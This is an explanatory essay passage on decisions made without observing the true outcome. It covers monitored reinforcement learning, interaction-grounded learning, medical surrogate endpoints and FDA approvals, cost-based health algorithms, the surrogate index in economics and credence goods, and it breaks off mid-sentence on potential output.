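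*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tested the idea on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. It sees its reward only in steps when it asks to be monitored, and each request deducts 0.2 points. The best plan is to ask for monitoring while learning and then stop asking.

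One program treated every hidden reward as zero. It valued watering a dry plant at 0 points with the monitor off and 0.8 points with it on, so it never stopped asking to see the reward. Another program ignored every step with a hidden reward, and learned to ask whenever it watered. A third learned to predict rewards from those it had seen, and used its predictions when the reward was hidden. It soon stopped asking and kept watering correctly. It did best because it was the only one that gave correct watering its full value when the reward was hidden.

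### Assuming the worst

The agent can in principle learn the best behaviour if it can eventually see every reward. If some rewards are never observable, the best behaviour may depend on their values, and Parisi and colleagues call such a problem unsolvable. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim instead for minimax-optimal behaviour, which does best assuming that every reward the agent can never observe has its lowest possible value.

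In one example, an agent can go left, up or right. It learns that there are gold bars above and a snake on the right. There is either a snake or a treasure chest on the left, but the agent never sees the result of going there. The minimax-optimal choice is to go up, even if the treasure is on the left.

An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards that it could have observed. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which it tries to reveal unseen rewards and episodes in which it treats those rewards as bad and tries to score well. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of steps on which it behaves noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy has a limit proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any observable reward. The limit is thus 20 times higher if the monitor shows a reward 5% of the time than if it always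 does.

One test of the algorithm used a small maze with a treasure chest worth 1 point, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several squares whose rewards were always hidden. The algorithm found the minimax-optimal route even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. An earlier algorithm by Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the squares with hidden rewards, because it started with random guesses about those rewards and never received evidence to correct them. Over 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm clearly did better in 43 and about equally well in five. In the maze with the unreliable monitor, providing the new algorithm with a model of the monitor in advance reduced the number of steps it needed by 30% on average.

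The maze favoured pessimism because the hidden squares really were worth −10. The new algorithm would have avoided them just as carefully if they had held a large reward. Some of its advantage in the maze also came from its starting assumptions. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier algorithm would eventually learn to avoid the hidden squares too if it started with pessimistic guesses.

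Pessimism can also be a bad rule outside mazes. If nobody could ever check whether bed nets save lives, a pessimistic Alice would assume they save none and keep her money. She would probably do better to reason from what she knows about mosquitoes and nets. Similarly, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot applies what it learned from monitored plants to plants whose rewards it can never see. It came close to the best possible behaviour in some problems that are formally unsolvable.

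This works only if the unseen cases resemble the seen ones, and the robot can't tell from its data whether they do. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that their programs sometimes extrapolated wrongly and so behaved badly. They propose training several models of the reward and choosing actions that do well according to the most pessimistic few. This is less extreme than assuming the worst possible reward, but it helps only if the models' predictions differ. If all the models make the same mistake about the unmonitored plants, the robot will be confident in a wrong prediction.

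### Working out the reward from reactions

Sometimes an agent never sees a reward but does see something the reward affects. Xie, Langford and colleagues proposed interaction-grounded learning for this situation in 2021, with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user. The arm reads the user's muscle signals, makes a movement and observes a reaction, but it isn't given any labels showing which reactions indicate a correct movement.

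Suppose the arm can make ten movements, and only one is right at any moment. The user smiles 80% of the time after a right movement and 10% of the time after a wrong one, and frowns otherwise. If the arm is right a share q of the time, then

share of smiles = 0.10 + 0.70q

The arm could therefore improve by seeking smiles, but it has no information that smiles are good. If it sought frowns instead, it would learn to be wrong every time.

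The solution is to compare what the arm can achieve with what random movements produce. Random movements are right 10% of the time and produce 17% smiles and 83% frowns. By learning to respond to the muscle signals, the arm can raise the share of smiles to 80%, a gain of 63 percentage points, but it can raise the share of frowns only to 90%, a gain of seven. Because random movements are usually wrong, accuracy has far more room to rise than to fall, so the reaction with the larger possible gain must be the one that means success.

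This argument relies on two assumptions. One is that random behaviour rarely succeeds. With two movements instead of ten, the arm could raise the rate of smiles or frowns by the same amount and couldn't tell which to seek. The three doctors' agreement rates were similarly ambiguous about whether they did better or worse than chance. The other assumption is conditional independence, which means that among right movements, and among wrong ones, the reaction must not depend on the muscle signals or on which movement was made. If the user laughs whenever the hand makes a fist, the arm may learn to make fists. Later versions of the method let the reaction depend on the movement too, but they need other assumptions.

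### Caring about what no experiment could reveal

Kosoy's definition excludes some things that people seem to value. A believer may want to please a god who never gives a sign, and someone may want to keep a promise to a friend who has died, whether or not the friend could ever know. It would be strange to say that these people have no goals.

The theorem describes which rewards an agent can estimate by experiment, but an agent can still act on its beliefs about the others. If the learner with the unchanging screen starts out 70% sure that the left button is the correct one, it should press left and expect 0.7 points a round. But it will be just as unsure after a million rounds, so if the left button is the wrong one, it will keep pressing it forever.

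Death is a harder case, because the agent may care about things that other people can easily check. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking the bullets with its body. Onlookers will see whether the person survives, but the robot won't. Suppose the robot receives one special observation forever after it is destroyed. All worlds after its death are then the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't.

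One way round this is to treat the destroyed robot as a ghost that continues to observe the world but can't affect it. If a camera in the room kept recording, for example, the ghost would see different things depending on whether the person lived or died. Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. Another option is to allow rewards that the robot can't observe, so that different worlds after its death can have different values. This handles self-sacrifice easily, but the guarantees about learning no longer apply.

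Kosoy prefers an approach called delegative reinforcement learning, which gives the agent an adviser. The agent can hand decisions to the adviser and so avoid irreversible mistakes that the adviser knows about. The adviser could also tell the robot which deaths are worthwhile. Kosoy expects that a learning guarantee could be proved for such an agent, but leaves the proof to future work.

Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others may be following advice of this kind from their families or society. This would explain how someone can value a future they won't live to see. It wouldn't explain why all of humanity would decide to sacrifice itself, because there would be nobody outside humanity to give the advice. Kosoy finds this limit intuitive. But someone could coherently want whales to survive even at the cost of the human race, though they would have to choose without ever learning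 whether it had worked.

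## Surrogate outcomes in medicine

A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent strokes never sees the strokes it prevents, but does see the patient's blood pressure fall. Researchers can find out whether the drug prevents strokes by comparing people who take it with people who don't. But many trials measure only blood pressure, which then serves as a surrogate outcome, a proxy for the outcome patients care about.

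Trials measure surrogates instead of the real outcome mainly to save time and money. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients who have a stroke each year from 2% to 1.5%. A one-year trial would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with about 280 patients would have the same chance of detecting that effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, also says in *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* that waiting for the real outcome is sometimes unethical. It based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate.

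### Correlates, mediators and valid surrogates

People with heart failure often have swollen legs, and those with worse swelling tend to be sicker. Swelling is therefore a correlate of death, meaning that it helps predict who will die. But tight stockings that squeeze fluid out of the legs do nothing for the heart. A trial that measured only swelling could make them look like a treatment for heart failure.

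A mediator is a step in the causal chain from the treatment to the outcome. High blood pressure damages arteries in the brain, so a drug that lowers it prevents some strokes. A mediator can still mislead researchers, because the drug may also affect strokes in other ways.

A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, write that every proposed definition requires a surrogate to be a mediator, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome through it. This requirement seems slightly too strict. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Creatinine does little harm itself, but its level shows how well the kidneys are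 working.

According to *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, an international body that sets standards for drug trials looks for three kinds of evidence that a marker can stand in for an outcome: a plausible biological link between the two, studies in which the marker predicts the outcome, and trials in which treatments' effects on the marker match their effects on the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors had the first two kinds of evidence for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but not the third.

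### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that these beats are a risk factor for sudden death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. It seemed reasonable that an extra beat could set off a fatal rhythm and that suppressing the beats would save lives. Researchers tried to test this in the 1970s and 1980s, but their studies were too small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club.

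The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started a larger trial in June 1987, at 27 clinical centres. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Under the design described in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, each patient first tried drugs openly, so doctors could see whether one suppressed the extra beats. Only those who responded entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they got.

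In April 1989, the organisers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Echt and colleagues reported the final count of deaths, with patients followed for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
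| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the drugs had made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 63 to 26 less than once in a thousand trials. The organisers continued to test a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

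Doctors had prescribed such drugs for years without noticing the harm. Suppose a cardiologist gave encainide or flecainide to 20 patients like those in the trial. At the trial's rates, about 1.7 of them would die within ten months, compared with about 0.7 without the drugs. One extra death among 20 people with damaged hearts would look like a result of the disease, and each heart recording would show fewer extra beats, as the cardiologist had predicted. Non-fatal problems gave little warning either, since Echt and colleagues found that fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

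The cardiologist could not have relied on published death rates either. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a low rate compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. The death rate on the drugs would have looked less alarming than it was when compared with those studies. The researchers found the error because they counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a randomly assigned control group.

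The trial could not show how the drugs affect other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too broadly by avoiding flecainide in people with heart conditions the trial didn't study.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Prentice wanted a test of whether Z affects S to be a valid test of whether Z affects T. His central condition is

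P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means once someone knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome. For example, if a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of stroke. The treatment must also affect S, and S must be related to T.

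Researchers can check the condition only with outcomes from people who took the drug. A trial that measures those outcomes already shows the drug's effect on them, so the surrogate is no longer needed for that drug. The condition may not hold for the next drug, which may work differently.

The condition also requires that patients with the same marker reading have the same outcomes on the drug as on placebo, which is hard to confirm. Suppose that among such patients, 3% of those on the drug die and 2% of those on placebo. With 500 of them in each group, a trial would fail to detect this difference more than four times in five, and the marker would appear to meet the condition.

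The comparison also isn't quite fair, even in a randomised trial. Patients who still have extra beats despite taking a drug may have worse hearts than patients who have extra beats without it. Comparing patients by their readings after treatment therefore brings back the differences that randomisation was supposed to remove.

A valid test of whether there is any effect doesn't measure how large the effect is. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) treats predicting the size of the effect as a separate problem from the hypothesis test Prentice had in mind.

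### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the outcome, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. They called this the surrogate paradox. If ACE stands for the average causal effect of one thing on another, and higher values of S and Y are better, then it is possible that

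ACE(treatment → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(treatment → Y) < 0

Suppose a marker raises the risk of death from 2% to 4%, and every patient in a trial has it. A drug clears the marker in 80% of them. Someone who looks only at the marker would predict a mortality of

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%

But the drug also damages the heart, which adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk. The true mortality is 5.4%, compared with 4% without treatment, so the drug causes deaths although it appears to prevent them. Even a drug of the same kind that cleared the marker in every patient would have a mortality of 5%.

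The paradox can also arise when the drug has no side effects. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are robust and 200 are frail. Robust patients have a 1% risk of death with or without the marker. Frail patients have a 10% risk with it and a 5% risk without it. The drug affects survival only through the marker. It tends to clear the marker in robust patients and cause it in frail ones.

| | Robust patients with marker | Frail patients with marker | All patients with marker | Expected deaths |
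|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 400 | 120 | 520 | 24 |
| With the drug | 80 | 180 | 260 | 27 |

Without the drug, 3.1% of patients with the marker die, compared with 1.7% of those without it. A researcher who knew only these rates and saw the drug halve the number of patients with the marker would predict about 20 deaths, but deaths would actually rise from 24 to 27. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the paradox to the combination of an unobserved true outcome and an unmeasured factor, here frailty, that affects both the marker and the outcome.

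*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three conditions from Parast and colleagues that rule out the paradox. For a harmful marker like this one, the conditions are that patients with the marker die more often whether or not they take the drug, that the drug makes the marker less common, and that treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker reading. Both invented drugs meet the first two conditions and fail the third. In the second example, 7.2% of treated patients with the marker die, compared with 3.1% of untreated patients with the marker. Researchers would discover this only by counting deaths among people who took the drug.

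Other researchers have studied how much harm a treatment could do despite a good surrogate result. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Ma and colleagues derived limits on the share of patients who are harmed despite a favourable marker in 2021. In 2025, Hsiao and colleagues studied how far a new trial can differ from earlier ones before the surrogate paradox becomes possible.

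### Validation across many trials

One trial provides a single comparison between a drug's effect on a surrogate and its effect on the outcome. A collection of trials can show whether the two effects usually go together. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out this approach. Write α for the effect on the surrogate in one trial and β for the effect on the outcome. Researchers fit a line through the trials:

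β = a + bα + error

If the points lie close to the line, α predicts β well. The intercept a is the effect on the outcome predicted for a drug that leaves the surrogate unchanged, so a value far from zero suggests that the drugs affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture.

A surrogate can be strongly associated with the final outcome across patients without being strongly associated with it across trials, and *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* says validation needs both. For example, cancer patients whose tumours shrink may live longer than those whose tumours don't, partly because they were healthier to begin with, so a drug that shrinks more tumours might not help people live longer. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, describe the association between the usual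 cancer surrogates and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

Blood pressure has been a much more reliable surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. The size of the benefit for particular diseases varied between drug classes. The FDA also accepts the amount of HIV in the blood as grounds for full approval of HIV drugs. This makes biological sense because the virus causes the disease and the drugs attack it directly.

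Blood sugar has a more mixed record. The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that later studies, including a six-year trial with 4,447 patients, found more hospital stays for heart failure, possibly more heart attacks, and no reduction in cardiovascular risk. The drug left the European market in 2010. Blood sugar did not capture all of the drug's effects, but lowering it can prevent other complications of diabetes, and the FDA still lists a long-term measure of it among the common surrogates.

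*Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate benefits by more than 40%, relative to trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the trials, but it is still a good reason to expect less benefit from a drug than its surrogate results suggest.

A line fitted to past trials predicts the effect of a new drug only if the new drug works like the old ones. The FDA's table therefore lists each surrogate with a disease and usually a type of drug, and the agency decides case by case whether to accept it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that the table has over 200 surrogates, and that reviews have found too little evidence for many supposedly validated ones. A researcher quoted by MDedge complains that the table leaves out the most important column,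 the evidence for each surrogate.

### Approving drugs early

In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), FDA prefers trials that directly measure how patients feel, function or survive, but it allows validated surrogates to support full approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS crisis. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial.

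Three groups of researchers have tracked what happened to these drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. Naci and colleagues studied those from 2012 to 2020, so the two samples overlap. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports a study of drugs and vaccines for other diseases, from 2013 to 2024. In the table, a drug approved for two cancers counts twice.

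| | Tibau and colleagues | Naci and colleagues | Study reported by AJMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 166 | 90 | 50 |
| Later received full approval | 102 | 51 | 19 |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 34 | 23 | 28 |
| Evidence of benefit to patients | 34 of the 102 extended survival | 27 of the 90 extended survival | 9 of the 19 rested on clinical outcomes |

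Full approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a drug helps people live longer. In Naci and colleagues' sample, trials found no survival benefit for 30 approvals, and for the other 33 nobody knows yet whether there is one. Trials can miss a survival benefit because patients in the control group sometimes switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse. A cancer drug that doesn't extend life may still relieve symptoms. In Tibau and colleagues' study, 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life found an improvement.

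The case for early approval is strong. A confirmatory trial often takes about three years, and many people with advanced cancer will not live that long. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the policy with earlier access to HIV drugs, to imatinib for a form of leukaemia and to the cancer drug pembrolizumab. They cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

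Naci and colleagues estimated the effect of early access on patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Compared with waiting for every confirmatory trial, FDA's early approvals gave 178,708 patients a total of 76,164 extra years of life, about five months each. However, three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, 59% of it on uses with no survival benefit.

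Accelerated approval works only if the confirmatory trial measures something closer to what patients want than the surrogate. FDA removes a surrogate from its table when confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, so it can learn from its mistakes. But in the study AJMC describes, seven of the 19 full approvals relied on the same outcome as the original accelerated approval. Measuring a surrogate again can confirm that the drug changes it, but gives little evidence about whether the change helps anyone.

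A confirmatory trial also has little value if its result doesn't affect the decision. In June 2023, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it led patients' bodies to make a shortened version of a missing muscle protein. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, an improvement in movement after a year, but the FDA still gave the drug full approval in June 2024 (Clinical Leader, 2026). Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that several treated children later died.

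Congress had already tightened the rules in 2022, after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it cleared protein plaques from the brain, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned in protest. The agency can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can withdraw drugs faster. The first power should help, since drugs in Tibau and colleagues' study that already had a trial under way took a median of 2.8 years to reach full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others.

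These rules don't apply when the FDA grants full approval on a surrogate from the start. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 cancer approvals. Survival was the main outcome for 40% of approvals in 2006–2010 but 18.7% in 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share based on how many patients' tumours shrank rose from 10% to 42.6%. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were full approvals, which don't require the company to find out whether patients live longer.

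### Predicting costs instead of health needs

Hospitals and insurers use proxies as well. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that chose patients for a programme of extra care meant for people with the greatest health needs. Insurance records don't measure need, so the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

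The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

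The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not have exposed it, because those predictions were accurate. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity in chronic illnesses by 84%.

In 2021, Obermeyer and other researchers published a guide that advises organisations to write down what they ideally want an algorithm to predict and compare it with what the algorithm actually predicts. A 2024 federal rule required health care organisations that receive government money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools, but it didn't specify what the tools should predict. Even a count of chronic illnesses is a proxy, because it comes from diagnoses, and someone who is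 ill but can't get an appointment may still look healthy.

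## Unobserved quantities in economics

A government that funds job training wants trainees to be employed years later, but it has to decide much sooner whether to keep funding it. Economists face this problem as often as medical researchers do, and they also use early results as surrogates for the long-term outcome. Other quantities they study can never be observed directly, such as how much an economy could produce or how happy people are.

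### Long-run effects and the surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early results into a single prediction of the long-run outcome. The method needs two sets of data. In an experiment, researchers know who got the treatment and what the early results were, but not the final outcome. In a second set, usually older records, they know the early results and the final outcome, but not who got the treatment. They use the older records to work out m(S), the average outcome among people with early results S, and call this prediction the surrogate index. The estimated long-run effect is then

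average of m(S) among treated people − average of m(S) among untreated people

with both averages taken from the experiment. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with $100 a year more in adult earnings, and each extra point in reading with $50. The predicted effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $50, or $500 a year.

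This is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that treated and untreated people in the experiment were alike to begin with, apart from differences the researchers can adjust for. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition from medicine, means that the early results capture the treatment's whole effect. If smaller classes also improve pupils' social skills, and employers pay for those, test scores miss part of the benefit. Comparability means that people with the same early results have the same average outcome in both sets of data. It would fail if employers valued maths more when the older pupils started work than they do now.

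Adding early results can make surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges its advertisements by how many people click on them. Clicks may predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would probably reduce the error. But the two sets of data cannot contradict the three assumptions together, because neither contains anyone whose treatment and final outcome are both known.

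To test the method, Athey and colleagues used a completed experiment on GAIN, a programme California introduced in the 1980s to help welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set these long-run results aside and tried to predict them with an index built from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

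| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true figure. Assuming that the early effect would last would have led to an overestimate of more than 80%, because the effect faded.

The result is impressive, but nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. After two quarters the index showed only half the true effect, which became clear only from the nine-year results. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several earlier studies.

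They also used the data they had set aside to check the assumptions. As surrogacy requires, knowing whether someone had been in the programme made almost no difference to their predicted employment rate once six quarters of their early results were known. But comparability failed, since the employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early results and background. This had little effect on the estimate here, but the estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) work out the range of effects that remains possible when surrogacy fails.

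Later checks have found that surrogate estimates can be too low or too high. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared surrogate estimates with results from nine long-running trials in developing countries, and found that the estimates tended to be too low. This would happen if an index missed some of the ways a programme helps people. But if people with more free time watch more of a streaming service both this month and next year, the records will exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing now increases later viewing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that the resulting estimates overstate long-run effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for such cases.

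Internet companies have the most experience with the problem, since they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a short-run effect rarely has the opposite sign from the long-run one. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

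Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Facebook sent another group only the most relevant notifications, and that group spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

The sign of an effect is also easier to estimate than its size. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Estimates of the long-run effect based on ordinary user records were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a better result. An index built from early data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But Sigerson and colleagues caution that such checks often have too little data to detect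 a failure.

A company with many past experiments can compare their short-run and long-run effects directly, much as medical researchers fit a line through past trials. But the estimated effects can be strongly correlated even when the experiments have no real effect. If analysts randomly split users into two groups and treat them the same, the group that happens to get more of the keen users will be more active both early and late. Across many such experiments, this produces a strong relationship between the short-run and long-run estimates. One remedy is to split the users of each experiment in half, then measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

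Even a good index can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. If users who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a company might send everyone a notification on the seventh day. More people would return that day, but they might not stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking an index.

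### Services that buyers can't judge

A driver who pays for a new car part may never find out whether the old one was worn out. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence goods* for products and services of this kind. Buyers may notice how well off they are afterwards, but they can't tell whether they got what they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts these goods with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

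A dishonest mechanic can do more than the car needs (overtreatment), do too little to fix it (undertreatment), or bill for work that was never done (overcharging). Undertreatment is the easiest to notice, because the car still doesn't work. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs well, so the driver may be satisfied.

Dulleck and colleagues studied such markets in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had an even chance of needing a cheap or an expensive service, but didn't know which. The seller set a price for each, and the buyer decided whether to trade. If they traded, the seller found out what the buyer needed, then chose which service to provide and which price to charge. A sufficient service was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one nothing. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points to provide and the expensive one 6. If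 they didn't trade, buyer and seller each got 1.6 points.

The researchers varied the rules. Under liability, the seller had to provide a service that met the buyer's need. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which service the seller had provided, so the seller had to charge the matching price. The table shows the results when buyers couldn't choose among sellers or recognise them from earlier rounds.

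| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Undertreatment, among buyers who needed the expensive service | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Overtreatment, among buyers who needed the cheap service | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging, when sellers could do it | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Share of the possible gains from trade | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |

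Overtreatment was rare because it didn't pay. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. When neither rule applied, a seller who charged 8 made 6 points by providing the cheap service but only 2 by providing the expensive one.

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who charges 6 and 10 makes 4 points on either service and so has no reason to provide the wrong one, and buyers should prefer such a seller. But sellers rarely set prices that made the two profits equal. At prices of 6 and 8, they made more from the cheap service, whatever the buyer needed.

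Buyers did learn from the kind of cheating they could detect. After a service that met their need, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment. They still traded too much. Without liability, they averaged about 1 point a round when they could have earned 1.6 by staying out. Competition between sellers lowered prices by about 2 points but didn't reliably reduce undertreatment. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same unless buyers could also see which service they got.

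Real experts may have more reason to overtreat. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. According to The Journalist's Resource, he had a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity, for which Swiss dental guidelines recommend brushing and another check after a year. Even so, 28% of the dentists recommended treatment.

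Some of these dentists may have honestly disagreed with the guidelines. But the recommendations were more common at practices that could offer an early appointment, which suggests that some dentists were trying to fill empty appointments. The published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* adds that in ordinary visits dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient appeared to have a higher social status. The researchers could discover what the patient could not have learned from one visit because they knew what he needed and asked many dentists about the same teeth.

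Another way to detect overtreatment is to see what experts choose for themselves. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which an ordinary person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but the gap is large enough to raise suspicion of overtreatment.

Liability was the most effective remedy in the laboratory, but it guarantees only that the service is sufficient. It wouldn't have protected the dental patient, since a filling he didn't need would still have left him with a sound tooth. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review other remedies, including second opinions and separating diagnosis from treatment. Separation removes a conflict of interest found in Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe and the profit on each drug influences their choices. *On Doctors,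 Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a driver can also ask to see the old part. All three remedies can let the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, check a fact that was hidden.

### Potential output

Economists cannot directly observe an economy's potential output, which is roughly the amount it can produce without pushing up inflation. The output gap is actual output minus potential output. Central banks want to know the gap because a negative one suggests they can cut interest rates safely, while a positive one suggests that inflation will rise.

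In logarithms, the relationship is

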